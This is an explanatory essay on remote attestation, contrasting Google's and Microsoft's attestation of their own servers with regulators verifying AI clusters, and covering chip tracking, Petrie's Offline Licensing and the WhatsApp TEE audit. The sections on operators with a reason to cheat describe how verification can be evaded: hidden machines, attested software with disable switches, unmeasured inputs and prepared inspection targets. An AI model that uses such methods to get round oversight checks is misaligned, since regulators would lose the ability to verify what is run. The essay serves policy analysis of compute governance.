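# Why a cloud's attestation of its own servers is a poor model for regulators verifying AI clusters

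## What is remote attestation, and why do people cite the cloud as a precedent for regulators?

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party what hardware it uses and what software it started with. The computer sends digitally signed measurements, which the distant party checks against the values it expects. A hospital's system, for example, can refuse to send patient records to a machine that fails the check.

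Large cloud companies use remote attestation on their own servers. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes a practice in which a server receives no jobs or user data until its measurements match what Google intended it to run.

People who want governments to oversee advanced AI cite the cloud as a precedent because it seems to show that an automatic check of a whole fleet of servers already works. An AI cluster is also a building full of servers, and a regulator would rather not take the operator's word for what happens inside. Here a regulator is any outside authority, whether a national agency, an export-control office or a treaty body, and the operator is the company or state body that runs the data centre and has physical control of the machines. Whether the precedent helps a regulator depends on what attestation can prove about a machine and on who does each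 part of the checking.

### How a machine proves what it booted

Attestation relies on cryptographic hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the common SHA-256 function). This string, called a hash, can be used to identify the file, because the same file always gives the same hash, changing even one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. In attestation, a measurement is the hash of a piece of firmware, software or configuration, recorded by the hardware.

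A measurement identifies a file without describing what it does. Someone who sees an unfamiliar hash learns only that the machine loaded something unfamiliar. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind many of the relevant specifications, says that a software hash means little until someone ties it to something like an audit of the code.

Computers start in stages. Code in read-only memory (ROM) loads a small program, the bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next and records the hash before handing over control. The order matters because a doctored kernel that measured itself could record the hash of a clean kernel. Instead, the bootloader records the doctored kernel's hash before any of that kernel's code runs.

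Many machines keep the record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software can add to but can't freely overwrite. If *R* is the current value of a register and *m* is the next measurement, the new value is

*R*′ = H(*R* ‖ *m*),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two strings end to end. The final value depends on every stage and on the order in which the stages ran. Malicious code that takes over halfway can add more measurements, but it can't steer the register back to the value that a clean boot would have produced. That would require working the hash function backwards.

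No earlier stage measures the first stage in the chain, so everyone who uses the result must trust that stage and the key that signs the measurements. Together they form the root of trust, a small hardware component. Its manufacturer typically ensures that it holds a private key that never leaves the chip, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The signed set of measurements that the machine sends out is called the evidence.

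If evidence carried only a signature, an operator could save good evidence in January, change the software, and send the January evidence again in June. To prevent this, the checking party sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once, and the root of trust signs the nonce together with the measurements. According to *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) attestation architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, a correct nonce shows that the root of trust produced the signature after the request. It doesn't show when the machine took the measurements, which may be much older. A server that last restarted three months ago would return a new signature on three-month-old measurements.

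The last step is to compare the machine's measurements with reference values, which are the measurements a correctly configured machine should report. An attestation policy lists the devices and reference values that a given machine must show to pass. The check produces an attestation result, which can be detailed or just a pass or fail.

### Who does what

Birkholz and colleagues split this work into roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence, the verifier checks that evidence against the policy, and the relying party acts on the verdict. The verifier needs some information it can't work out alone, which two other roles supply. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device measures and signs properly, and a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements.

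The architecture doesn't specify who fills each role. An organisation can hold several roles or share one with others. The table shows two ways to assign the roles. The right-hand column is a plausible arrangement for regulators, since no standard scheme for them exists yet.

| Role | A cloud checking its own servers | A regulator checking an AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The cloud's server | The operator's server or AI chip |
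| Verifier | The cloud | The regulator, or a body it appoints |
| Relying party | The cloud, when it assigns jobs | The regulator, when it decides on a licence, an inspection or a penalty |
| Endorser | The chip's manufacturer, sometimes the cloud itself | The chip's manufacturer, sometimes the operator itself |
| Reference value provider | The cloud, with its firmware suppliers | The manufacturer for firmware, the operator for its own software |

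One company owns nearly everything in the middle column. It also writes the attestation policy, and it can write a good one because it bought and installed the machines and built most of the software. The Trusted Computing Group lists the questions behind a cloud's policy: whether an approved vendor made the device, whether it is in the expected data centre, and whether its code came from an approved repository and is the exact version meant for that machine. A cloud can answer these questions because it controls its vendors, supply chain and software deployment. A regulator controls none of these, so it would have to get many of the answers from the operator.

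A regulator checking a cluster of Nvidia chips could rely on Nvidia as the endorser, which usually isn't the operator. But cloud companies increasingly make their own chips, as the Trusted Computing Group notes, and in that case the company under inspection also vouches for the hardware.

### What a regulator would want to establish

Attestation is an answer to a particular question about a particular machine. A regulator's questions are broader, and they come in roughly four kinds.

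A valid attestation signature shows that a specific, genuine chip responded to the request, assuming nobody has extracted its key. Boot measurements don't include location, so a chip that starts the same software in Virginia and in Shenzhen produces the same hashes in both places. A chip that never responds produces no evidence, so the regulator can't count it.

Attestation is well suited to checking how chips are configured. Measurements can show which firmware version a machine loaded and, where the hardware records configuration, whether a required security feature was on at boot. The regulator still needs trustworthy reference values to compare these measurements against.

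Boot measurements only partly show a regulator what the chips ran. A machine that trains a new model and a machine that serves an old one may boot identical operating systems, so the boot record alone can't distinguish them. The kernel can extend the chain by measuring an application before it starts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more ambitious use of confidential-computing hardware, which isolates a customer's code on a machine whose operator the customer doesn't trust. Such hardware might attest to the exact program and model in use and return a signed hash of the inputs and outputs. The operator could keep the data private and later reproduce the hash to show which computation was signed. In 2024 the firmware to do this on existing hardware was lacking, and the paper warned that the overhead could be prohibitive at the largest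 scales.

**Completeness** means that nothing has been left out, and boot measurements don't establish it. A thousand machines can all produce valid evidence while the operator runs another that it never declared. Those thousand machines can also run undeclared work if the software they booted allows it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to let the operator prove that no undeclared workloads ran on the cluster. It proposes recording traffic on the data centre's link to the outside world, rather than at individual accelerators (the specialised chips that do the AI computation).

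Some regulators don't need all four. An export-control office may care mostly about where the chips already on its list are. A treaty body that limits large training runs needs to know what the chips ran and whether the declaration was complete, and boot measurements are weakest on those two questions.

### The argument from precedent

The claim that the technology already exists entered US politics because of chip smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, had said publicly that it couldn't track its products after sale.

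Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported the opposite view in May 2025. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer and particle physicist, said that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, said that "the technology to do it already exists". Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that Google already tracked the location of its in-house AI chips, and of others across its data centres, for security purposes. Google did not respond to a request for comment. Ten days later, eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address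 AI chip smuggling* (2025).

The general argument is that roots of trust already ship inside servers and AI chips, and that clouds have automated the checking and made it efficient enough to run on whole fleets. The cryptography works the same way whoever holds the verifier's keys, and the IETF architecture explicitly lets any organisation act as the verifier. On this view, giving that role to a regulator depends more on law and access than on new technology.

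This argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, because verifiers already use attestation to check hardware in somebody else's hands. In one use case that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model to a customer's device only after the device passes attestation, because the customer might try to extract the model. Cloud customers do something similar. Google's *Remote attestation overview* describes an external verifier that checks a customer's confidential virtual machine before the machine gets access to protected resources.

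The Google example is a weaker precedent than it appears, because the method Reuters describes for tracking exported chips uses a timed signal, not a boot measurement. A trusted server sends a request, the chip replies, and the server measures the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,500 kilometres away. Slow networks or deliberate delay by an operator can make the chip look further away than it is, but never nearer, so a slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away. The server must also verify that the right chip replied, using a signature from a root of trust with its own signing key.

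Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that such tracking would give a country-level location. He presented it as a way to separate chips that were very likely not smuggled from those that warrant investigation. The method seems well suited to that modest goal. Reuters did not explain how Google tracks its own chips. The only location field listed in Google's published attestation policy is a component's position inside a machine, which helps automated repair systems find the part. The chip tracking that lawmakers cite as a precedent may well be separate from the attestation system that Google documents.

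Industry has disputed even the modest version. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers may have been less doubtful. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Foster said company representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, Nvidia didn't confirm the account, and Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so his recollection deserves somewhat less weight.

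Events have since favoured the supporters. Nvidia will require some overseas clouds to use its Fleet Intelligence tool for US government audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was on its way into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Neither development settles the harder questions of what the chips ran and what the operator left out.

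### An open problem in 2024, and since

Researchers in AI governance had been more cautious than the lawmakers. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues listed remote attestation of disaggregated machines among the field's open problems. A disaggregated machine is a server with several roots of trust, each covering a different part, such as the main processor or a network card. The researchers wanted a way to verify which AI chips belong to the same cluster and to attest remotely to whether that configuration was acceptable. They cited Google's document on the subject and named two projects, Caliptra and OpenTitan, as possible starting points. They evidently did not think Google's system for its own fleet had solved the problem for governance.

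Some of the parts are now available. Google lists Caliptra as a component of its Titanium security architecture, where it gives each silicon package a unique identity and the means to attest. According to the Trusted Computing Group, newer accelerators also support a standard protocol for authenticated, encrypted connections between devices, which lets data pass between a protected virtual machine and an accelerator without exposing it to the host's operating system.

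*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that workload attestation on AI accelerators still needs research and development before it is fit for governance. Until confidential computing across a whole cluster is ready for production, the paper considers the technology better suited to bounded checks on a single chip than to attesting a full frontier training run. The Trusted Computing Group writes that for attestation to work effectively in a supercomputer with thousands of AI chips, every device and interconnect must behave perfectly, which it calls a challenge still to be met.

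*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates that an international agreement to regulate data-centre computations would be unverifiable if states implemented it today, but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. In one scheme the paper considers workable, states would build narrow-purpose verification hardware and install it in data centres. They would also create a separate data centre, verified by all parties, to run the computations needed for compliance checks without exposing anyone's secrets. This goes well beyond giving a regulator the verifier's role in an existing cloud system.

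## How does a cloud operator attest its own servers?

Google has the best-documented version of the cloud system that people cite as a precedent. It dates its description to May 2024 and warns that its systems may change. In a later account of its production controls, Google (2026) reports that it still uses measured boot with a hardware root of trust, so the foundation is current even if some details have changed.

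Google built the scheme largely for maintenance. Andersen (2021), a Google engineer, said its main goals were to recover from firmware vulnerabilities at scale and to reuse engineering work across many kinds of hardware. A cloud operator that learns of a flaw in its firmware has to patch a huge number of servers and then find the ones that missed the patch.

### Writing down what a server should contain

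When someone assembles or repairs a server, Google first creates a hardware model, which records the roots of trust that the server should contain. AI servers have more parts to attest than a main processor and a network card. Google's *PINT (Platform Integrity)*, a public set of formats and protocols for attestation, covers the firmware of graphics processors, network cards and the main board, though Google doesn't officially support it as a product.

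Google's control plane, the software that manages the fleet, updates the hardware model after part swaps and upgrades. It also records what software each server should have and which root of trust should measure each piece. It combines this record with the hardware model to create an attestation policy for each server. For each root of trust, the policy lists a certificate for checking its signatures, its unique hardware identity, its expected firmware version, and the measurement it should report for each boot stage.

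The policy includes the root of trust's own firmware because that firmware can have bugs too, and an attacker who took it over could sign false measurements. Google's design follows a pattern called the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). The manufacturer certifies a key that is unique to the chip. That key certifies a second key, which depends on both the chip and the firmware it runs, and the second key signs the measurements. When the firmware changes, the second key changes too, and the new key's certificate chain contains a hash of the new firmware. The verifier can therefore reject measurements from a root of trust whose firmware has a known flaw.

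The control plane signs the finished policy and stores it on the server that it describes. Although this is the same machine that Google wants to check, nobody can alter the policy without invalidating the signature. Google stores policies this way so that the job scheduler, which assigns work to servers, is always available. If the scheduler had to look up every policy in a central database, a fault in that database could stop Google from assigning work.

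A signature doesn't prevent someone from reusing an old policy. Suppose a server ran a flawed kernel last year, under a policy that listed that kernel as correct. If someone reinstalled both, the kernel would match the policy, and both would be genuine. To prevent this, Google gives every policy a unique serial number and revokes the old policy whenever it changes what the server should run. Google sends the revocation list to verifiers in advance, so they don't have to contact another service during a check. Until an updated list arrives, a verifier would presumably still accept the old policy. Google can push an emergency update when it needs a revocation to take effect quickly.

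### The challenge and the verdict

Google checks a server at set points in its management process, including just before the server receives work. The scheduler acts as the verifier. It fetches the policy from the server, checks the signature and confirms that Google hasn't revoked the policy. It then sends each root of trust a request for measurements, with a nonce.

These messages pass through a component on the server, such as the baseboard management controller, a small computer used to manage the server remotely. The scheme doesn't require trust in this component, because an attacker who controlled it could block the messages but couldn't produce a valid signature on false measurements.

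For each root of trust, the scheduler checks that:

- the signature leads back to the certificate in the policy
- the hardware identity and firmware version are the expected ones
- the nonce is the one it just sent
- the measurements match the reference values.

Every root of trust in the policy has to pass, so a server with a clean kernel can still fail because of its network card.

A server that passes receives short-lived credentials for its job and gets user data only after that. Google enforces the check by requiring these credentials for any meaningful action that involves other services on its network. A server that returns the wrong measurements, or none, gets no customer jobs.

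When a server fails attestation, Google's repair system receives an alert and tries to reimage the server automatically, installing a fresh copy of the intended software. The server runs no customer jobs until it passes. Google writes that a failure might come from an attack but that most failures come from bugs in software rollouts. If failures rise during a rollout, the system stops the rollout before it affects more servers and alerts engineers, who can roll the update back or release a corrected version.

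Automatic repair suits a company in Google's position. When a server fails for a harmless reason, Google temporarily loses some computing capacity. Reinstalling the software can fix a botched update or remove many kinds of malware, so the repair can begin before anyone knows which one caused the failure.

### Credentials that only the right software can unlock

Google also enforces the boot state without a challenge. Every production server has a machine credential, a key pair and certificate that identify it to other servers. Google uses a technique called sealing, which encrypts this credential so that the server can use it only after booting the intended software (Google, 2024). Titan, Google's own root-of-trust chip, controls the decryption key and makes the credential available only if the boot measurements match. If a server can use its credential, other servers have evidence that it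 booted correctly without asking it for measurements.

Sealing helps Google retire flawed software. Suppose researchers find a vulnerability in kernel version A. Google releases version B, issues each server a new credential that it can unlock only after booting version B, and revokes the old credentials. A server that still runs version A drops out of its cluster until Google updates it.

The same method works for Titan's own firmware. Titan's hardware derives its keys by version number, so firmware of version *v* can open a secret sealed to version *s* only if *s* ≤ *v*. After a serious bug, Google releases firmware with a higher version number and seals the new credentials to that number, so a chip with older firmware can't open them.

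### Microsoft's Host Attestation Service

Microsoft runs a similar check on its Azure cloud, verifying each server before it joins the fleet and takes on customer work. Microsoft says the fleet has millions of servers, with thousands more arriving every day and thousands of others being restarted, refreshed or repaired.

Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes the service that attests Azure's servers. Every Azure cluster contains a Host Attestation Service in a locked-down environment. A server, which Microsoft calls a host, sends the service a log of the measurements from its last boot. The log adds detail because a TPM register value can show that something differed but not what. A verifier can recompute the chain of hashes from the log and compare the result with the register. If they match, the verifier can trust the log and see which entry, if any, departs from the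 policy.

Some of Microsoft's checks concern settings. The service confirms that Secure Boot, which blocks low-level software without an approved signature, is on and that the lists of approved and revoked signatures are correct. It also confirms that debugging was off at boot, because a debugger can give someone access to a server's memory. After boot, a separate policy restricts which drivers and other privileged programs can run, and violations trigger alerts to Microsoft's security team.

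A host that passes receives credentials sealed to its own identity and to particular TPM register values. Only that host can unlock them, and it uses them to obtain further permissions. More recent Microsoft documents also make a server's access depend on passing checks. *Azure IaaS defense in depth built on secure by design principles* states that hardware checks the firmware, boot loader and operating system before a server joins the fleet. *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* describes Azure Boost, a dedicated controller that grants access only to systems with an approved security configuration.

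When a server fails attestation, Google says it starts with an automatic repair, whereas Microsoft says it blocks all communication with the host and opens an incident. Microsoft repairs the host and returns it to the fleet only after investigators have looked for the root cause and for signs of compromise. In both clouds, the company that owns the server also determines why it failed.

### A swapped network card

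In an invented example based on Google's scheme, a server's network card breaks, and a technician replaces it with a card of the same model. The new card has its own root of trust and therefore its own hardware identity, so the server's policy is out of date. Google updates the hardware model as part of the repair, and the control plane generates a new policy. The table compares the old and new policies.

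| Line in the policy | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number of the policy | 5120 | 8864 |
| Certificate for the card's signatures | The manufacturer's | Unchanged |
| Card's hardware identity | Card 1041 | Card 2377 |
| Firmware of the card's root of trust | Version 7 | Unchanged |
| Card's boot measurement | Hash of card firmware 3.2 | Unchanged |
| Everything about the main processor | Existing values | Unchanged |

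The control plane signs the new policy, stores it on the server and revokes policy 5120. Before assigning any work, the scheduler fetches policy 8864, checks that its signature is valid and that it isn't on the revocation list, and sends a nonce to each root of trust.

The main processor's root of trust returns the same measurements as before the repair. The new card returns a signature that traces back to the manufacturer's certificate. The certificate chain identifies the card as 2377, with version 7 on its root of trust, and the card's boot measurement matches the hash of firmware 3.2. All of this matches the policy, so the server passes, receives its credentials and returns to service.

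A small mistake in the repair would make the server fail attestation. If the spare card still had firmware 3.1, its measurement wouldn't match, and the server would fail until Google updated the card. The server would also fail if the hardware model still listed card 1041, even though the new card is genuine and has the right firmware. Reinstalling the server's software wouldn't fix that, because the error is in Google's records.

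An attack could cause the same failure as that clerical error. If a technician secretly fitted card 2377 to spy on traffic, the scheduler would find the same unexpected identity. Google couldn't tell the two cases apart from the measurements alone, but it could check whether anyone had ordered a repair on that server.

### Five conditions that make the verdict trustworthy

Google can rely on the verdict about the network card partly because of the cryptography and partly because of five features of its position as the server's owner.

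1. The operator wants the true answer and holds something the machine needs. Google would put its customers' data at risk if a compromised server passed, so the company has no reason to fake a pass. Individual employees might have one, and Google plans for that. Google lists rogue insiders among the threats that its hardware should resist, and Google requires a second person to approve access to its most critical services, with a narrow exception for emergencies in which staff are locked out. Google also controls the credentials, jobs and user data, so it can make a server useless until the server passes.

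2. The operator knows which machines exist. Google records its security chips before they reach a server. According to Google's *Titan hardware chip* (2025), automated equipment in a secure room at the factory has each new chip generate its own secret, with no people present, and then uploads the chip's public key to a Google database. When a new server joins the network, Google can look up its chip there. Microsoft depends more on outside suppliers, and Microsoft (2023) describes a scheme for them called Project Odyssey. Suppliers upload signed lists of the roots of trust they have made. Microsoft can check these identities during assembly, when the racks arrive and again at attestation, which exposes any unauthorised swap of a motherboard.

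3. The operator controls the building and the parts. Google (2024) describes six layers of physical controls, with locked enclosures around some racks. If a rack's door alarm sounds and a server's case opens, the network can isolate the rack and the affected workloads can wipe sensitive data. Where Google keeps servers in another company's data centre, it runs its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks, as Google (2024) explains. It also designs its own server boards and vets its component suppliers. This control covers gaps in attestation. A malicious device without a root of trust signs nothing, so the scheduler has no measurement to compare, and Google deals with the threat by leaving off the connectors that an attacker would use. Google's threat model also includes someone who taps the connection between the processor and its root of trust to steal the decrypted credential.

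4. The operator sees every measurement and wrote the reference values. Google's verifier receives the signed measurements themselves, so Google doesn't depend on anyone else's summary. It also knows what a matching hash means. Most of its production workloads run programs that Google built from peer-reviewed source code, so Google can trace a hash back to code that a second engineer approved. Google acknowledges that attestation is only as good as the infrastructure that builds the software. The control plane holds the key that signs the policies, which means that Google decides what counts as a correct server. If it approved the wrong kernel by mistake, every server with that kernel would pass.

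5. The operator knows why a measurement changed. Google schedules its own software updates and repairs, so it can compare a failure with what it was doing at the time. If thousands of servers report an unexpected kernel hash an hour after a rollout begins, the rollout is the obvious suspect. If one server reports an unknown hash when Google has scheduled no update or repair, an attack becomes more plausible. Google can then search its deployment records, question the technician and take the server apart.

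## What changes when the operator has a reason to cheat?

Google checks its own servers in case they have been compromised, so it wants an accurate result. A regulator checking the same servers has to consider that the company that owns them may be cheating. An operator that has trained a model above a legal limit gains nothing from an accurate check and may lose a lot.

The operator also chooses the software, so it can cheat without an unapproved kernel. It can build the forbidden behaviour into its official software and give the regulator that software's hash as the reference value. Suppose the law requires a company to screen every request to its model for misuse. The company could include the screen but add a setting that turns it off for certain customers. Every server would report the expected hash, and the evidence would be genuine. The regulator would have to read the code of every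 release to catch this.

The regulator's messages have to cross the operator's network, so the operator can block them. Google can tolerate blocked messages on its own network because a server that doesn't reply gets no work, but an operator's servers can keep working without replying to the regulator. A nonce stops the operator from replaying old evidence, but the operator can still blame a network fault on Monday, reinstall the declared software, and reply on Thursday.

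The operator decides which machines to enrol. If Google leaves a server out of its records, the server can't get credentials and sits idle, so Google has a reason to correct the mistake. But a server that an operator hides from a regulator keeps working as usual.

### A failed check that costs the operator nothing

Google can withhold credentials and jobs from a server that fails attestation, but a regulator usually supplies nothing that a cluster needs. The operator already has the chips, electricity, data and scheduler, and it issues its own credentials, so a training run continues even if the cluster fails the regulator's check partway through.

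The regulator then has to rely on the law, perhaps through a fine, a prosecution or the loss of a permit. That requires an identifiable company within a court's jurisdiction, proof the court will accept, and time.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, gives some idea of how much time. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed still imported at least 17,544 Nvidia processors that November, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). The criminal investigation was still open in late 2026. Megaspeed says it complies with export law, according to the news site Infobae, and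 investigators may end up agreeing. But if some of its chips did go to China, the investigation wouldn't have stopped them from working there.

New US measures rely on the same kind of sanction. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Infobae notes that the Act wouldn't let anyone switch those processors off. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* describes a November 2026 rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The licence covers the shipment but provides no technical control over a chip once it arrives.

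Regulators have some leverage over large operators because they control permission to buy more chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, suggests that the US could ease approval of future purchases for companies that install a firmware update. A company that replaces its chips every few years would take that offer seriously, but one that already has enough chips for one forbidden training run might not.

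### Licences that a chip needs in order to run

The firmware update that Petrie has in mind would give regulators a more direct form of control. Under his design, called Offline Licensing, an AI chip stops working unless it has a current licence from a regulator. The licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's work. The chip handles it in four steps:

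1. At start-up, after verifying its firmware, the chip looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. If the licence is valid, the chip records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

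Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under eight days.

Such licences could do for a regulator roughly what short-lived credentials do for Google. The regulator could withhold the next licence until the operator sends good evidence, so a chip without that evidence would eventually stop working. Petrie proposes a version of this to prevent stockpiling, in which the regulator would ask for attestation that the chip had used its earlier licences before issuing more.

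But Google's check is harder to get around. When a Google server fails attestation, other services on Google's network refuse its connections, and the server can't change how they behave. A licensed chip has to stop itself, in a building owned by the party with a reason to keep it running. Petrie acknowledges that one vulnerable firmware release could let an owner evade the scheme indefinitely by never installing the fix. Google doesn't have this problem because it installs its own updates.

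The licence also limits only how long a chip runs. Petrie chose clock cycles partly because he wanted to turn chips on or off without controlling what they do. Issuing a licence therefore doesn't help a regulator tell training from ordinary use of a model.

Short licences let the regulator stop a cheating operator sooner, but they may use up scarce memory on the chip. To stop owners from reusing licences, Petrie would record each one in tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and he guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, a hundred eight-day licences would last a little over two years. Longer licences would make the fuses last longer, but a cheating operator could then keep working for longer after the regulator decided to cut it off. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a random number at each start-up and wait for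 a signed reply, which removes the need for fuses but makes the system more complex.

Petrie's basic design would inconvenience even honest operators, because a chip loses the rest of its allowance whenever it powers down. A cluster of 100,000 chips on eight-day licences would need about 13,000 new licences a day, so licensing would have to be automated. The regulator's signing key would also become a target for thieves, since anyone who had it could license smuggled chips. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence.

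Nvidia objects to any remote disabling of chips. In August 2025, its chief security officer wrote that backdoors and kill switches "would be a gift to hackers", as Freedom Bunker reports. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable. Petrie's design avoids part of the problem because chips stop when new licences fail to arrive, so there is no stop command for a hacker to send. A hacker could still cause an expensive shutdown by blocking licences for long enough.

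Bill Foster, the congressman who backs the Chip Security Act, told Reuters in May 2025 that his second goal, after location tracking, was to stop AI chips from booting without a proper licence under export controls. Reuters described this as the more technically complex goal. According to Infobae, he announced in November 2026 that he would propose a bill the following year requiring licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

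The burden of such a law would depend heavily on how long the licences lasted and who issued them. Petrie argues that chipmakers probably shouldn't make the decisions, because they might be reluctant to refuse a customer for fear of bad publicity. In 2024 he estimated that chips with common security features could support a firmware version within a year, and said that Nvidia's H100 appeared to have those features.

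### Confidential computing already distrusts the operator

Supporters of the cloud precedent have a good reply to all this. Cloud customers already use attestation to protect themselves from the cloud.

When a customer rents a confidential virtual machine, the chip encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the operator's software can't read. The customer sends its data or decryption keys only after the machine passes attestation. Like a regulator, the customer treats the operator as a possible adversary. If attestation fails, the operator loses the customer's business.

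Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a company called Tinfoil have published designs that use trusted execution environments (TEEs), the isolated areas in which confidential computing runs, to keep users' AI requests private from the company that runs the service. A user's app checks the attestation evidence before it sends anything. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), an essay written on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this practice to regulation and argues that an auditor could do much the same. The software inside the TEE could screen every request for misuse and keep a tamper-evident log. The hardware would attest that this exact software was running, so the auditor would never have to see a user's messages.

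In the conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) makes a similar case for whole data centres. He proposes linking the attestation of individual chips with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls, so that an AI company could continuously prove to a regulator that it meets security requirements. Aarne and Gloria Z both expect commercial demand to drive much of the development. Companies already want to convince customers that their data is private, so a regulator could build on equipment that companies have their own reasons to buy.

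Attestation doesn't depend on the operator's goodwill, because even an operator who dislikes the result can't forge it, at least without breaking the hardware. But a regulator needs to know much more than a customer does, and has less bargaining power.

| | A cloud checking its own servers | A customer renting a confidential machine | A regulator checking an AI cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might cheat | An intruder or a rogue employee | The operator | The operator |
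| Who chose the software | The cloud | The customer | The operator |
| What the checking party can withhold | Credentials, jobs and user data | Its data and decryption keys | Usually nothing |
| What the result has to cover | Every server in service | One virtual machine | Every machine and all its work |

A customer who rents a machine to analyse medical records doesn't care what else the cloud is doing, because an undeclared training run on the next rack doesn't affect the privacy of the records. But a regulator that limits training may be inspecting the cluster specifically to find such a run.

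A regulator also has no secret to release. Gloria Z recommends that a model's developer release the model's decryption key only after the machine passes attestation, which protects a developer who rents somebody else's data centre. If the developer owns the data centre, the company under inspection also holds the key. A law could require the developer to give the key to the regulator, but the developer trained the model and could have kept an unencrypted copy.

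Users of a service like WhatsApp are somewhat closer to a regulator's position, because they didn't write the code that handles their messages. Gloria Z treats their problem as harder than that of someone who rents a machine to run their own software. Users need published code or an independent audit to learn whether the attested program protects them.

### What the WhatsApp measurements left out

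WhatsApp lets users ask an AI model to summarise messages that its owner, Meta, isn't supposed to be able to read. Trail of Bits, a security company, put 12 weeks of effort into auditing the system before launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 problems, eight of them high severity. Several would have let an attacker defeat the system while the attestation still passed.

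One problem was that the system loaded environment variables, the settings a program reads as it starts, after the hardware had taken its measurement (Trail of Bits, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). One of these variables, LD_PRELOAD, can make a program load extra code. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to add code that sent every message to a secret server, without changing the measurement.

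The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. The host software, which the operator controls, could have supplied tables that listed fake devices and gave them access to protected memory. An attacker could then have read messages or encryption keys from a virtual machine whose attestation report showed no problem.

The way WhatsApp checked the reports also caused problems. It relied on the firmware to report which security patches were in place, so compromised firmware could have falsified this information. The reports also contained no nonce, so someone who broke into a single machine once could have saved its report and connection keys, then used them to impersonate a genuine server indefinitely.

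Meta now restricts the environment variables, and a new bootloader verifies the ACPI tables, so tampering with them changes the measurement. WhatsApp checks the patch level against a certificate signed by AMD, the processor's manufacturer, and each attestation report includes a random value from the user's connection. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four, and chose not to fix eight less serious ones, giving a reason for each. Outsiders still had difficulty rebuilding the exact software image from its source code, which they would need to do to confirm that the running code matches the published code.

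Trail of Bits regards these as implementation mistakes, not basic flaws in the technology, and thinks other systems are likely to repeat them. The outcome is fairly encouraging for WhatsApp's users, because an independent team found the gaps and Meta closed the serious ones. Meta had a reason to cooperate, since a privacy feature that leaks messages is bad for business.

A regulator couldn't count on that cooperation. An insider at Meta would have had to exploit the gap in secret, but a dishonest operator could create the same gap on purpose and describe it as ordinary configuration. The regulator would have to find every input that affects the software's behaviour and confirm that the measurement covers it. Gloria Z thinks such gaps may be the most likely way for attestation to fail, because an adversary can exploit them without breaking any cryptography.

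WhatsApp's users also benefit from being part of a crowd. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) sets a goal that an attacker shouldn't be able to target a particular user without trying to compromise the whole system. A regulator is easier to single out, and an operator that recognises the regulator's requests could direct them to machines it has prepared for inspection. A regulator could pose as an ordinary user of a public chatbot, but this wouldn't work on a cluster that only trains models, because it has no public users.

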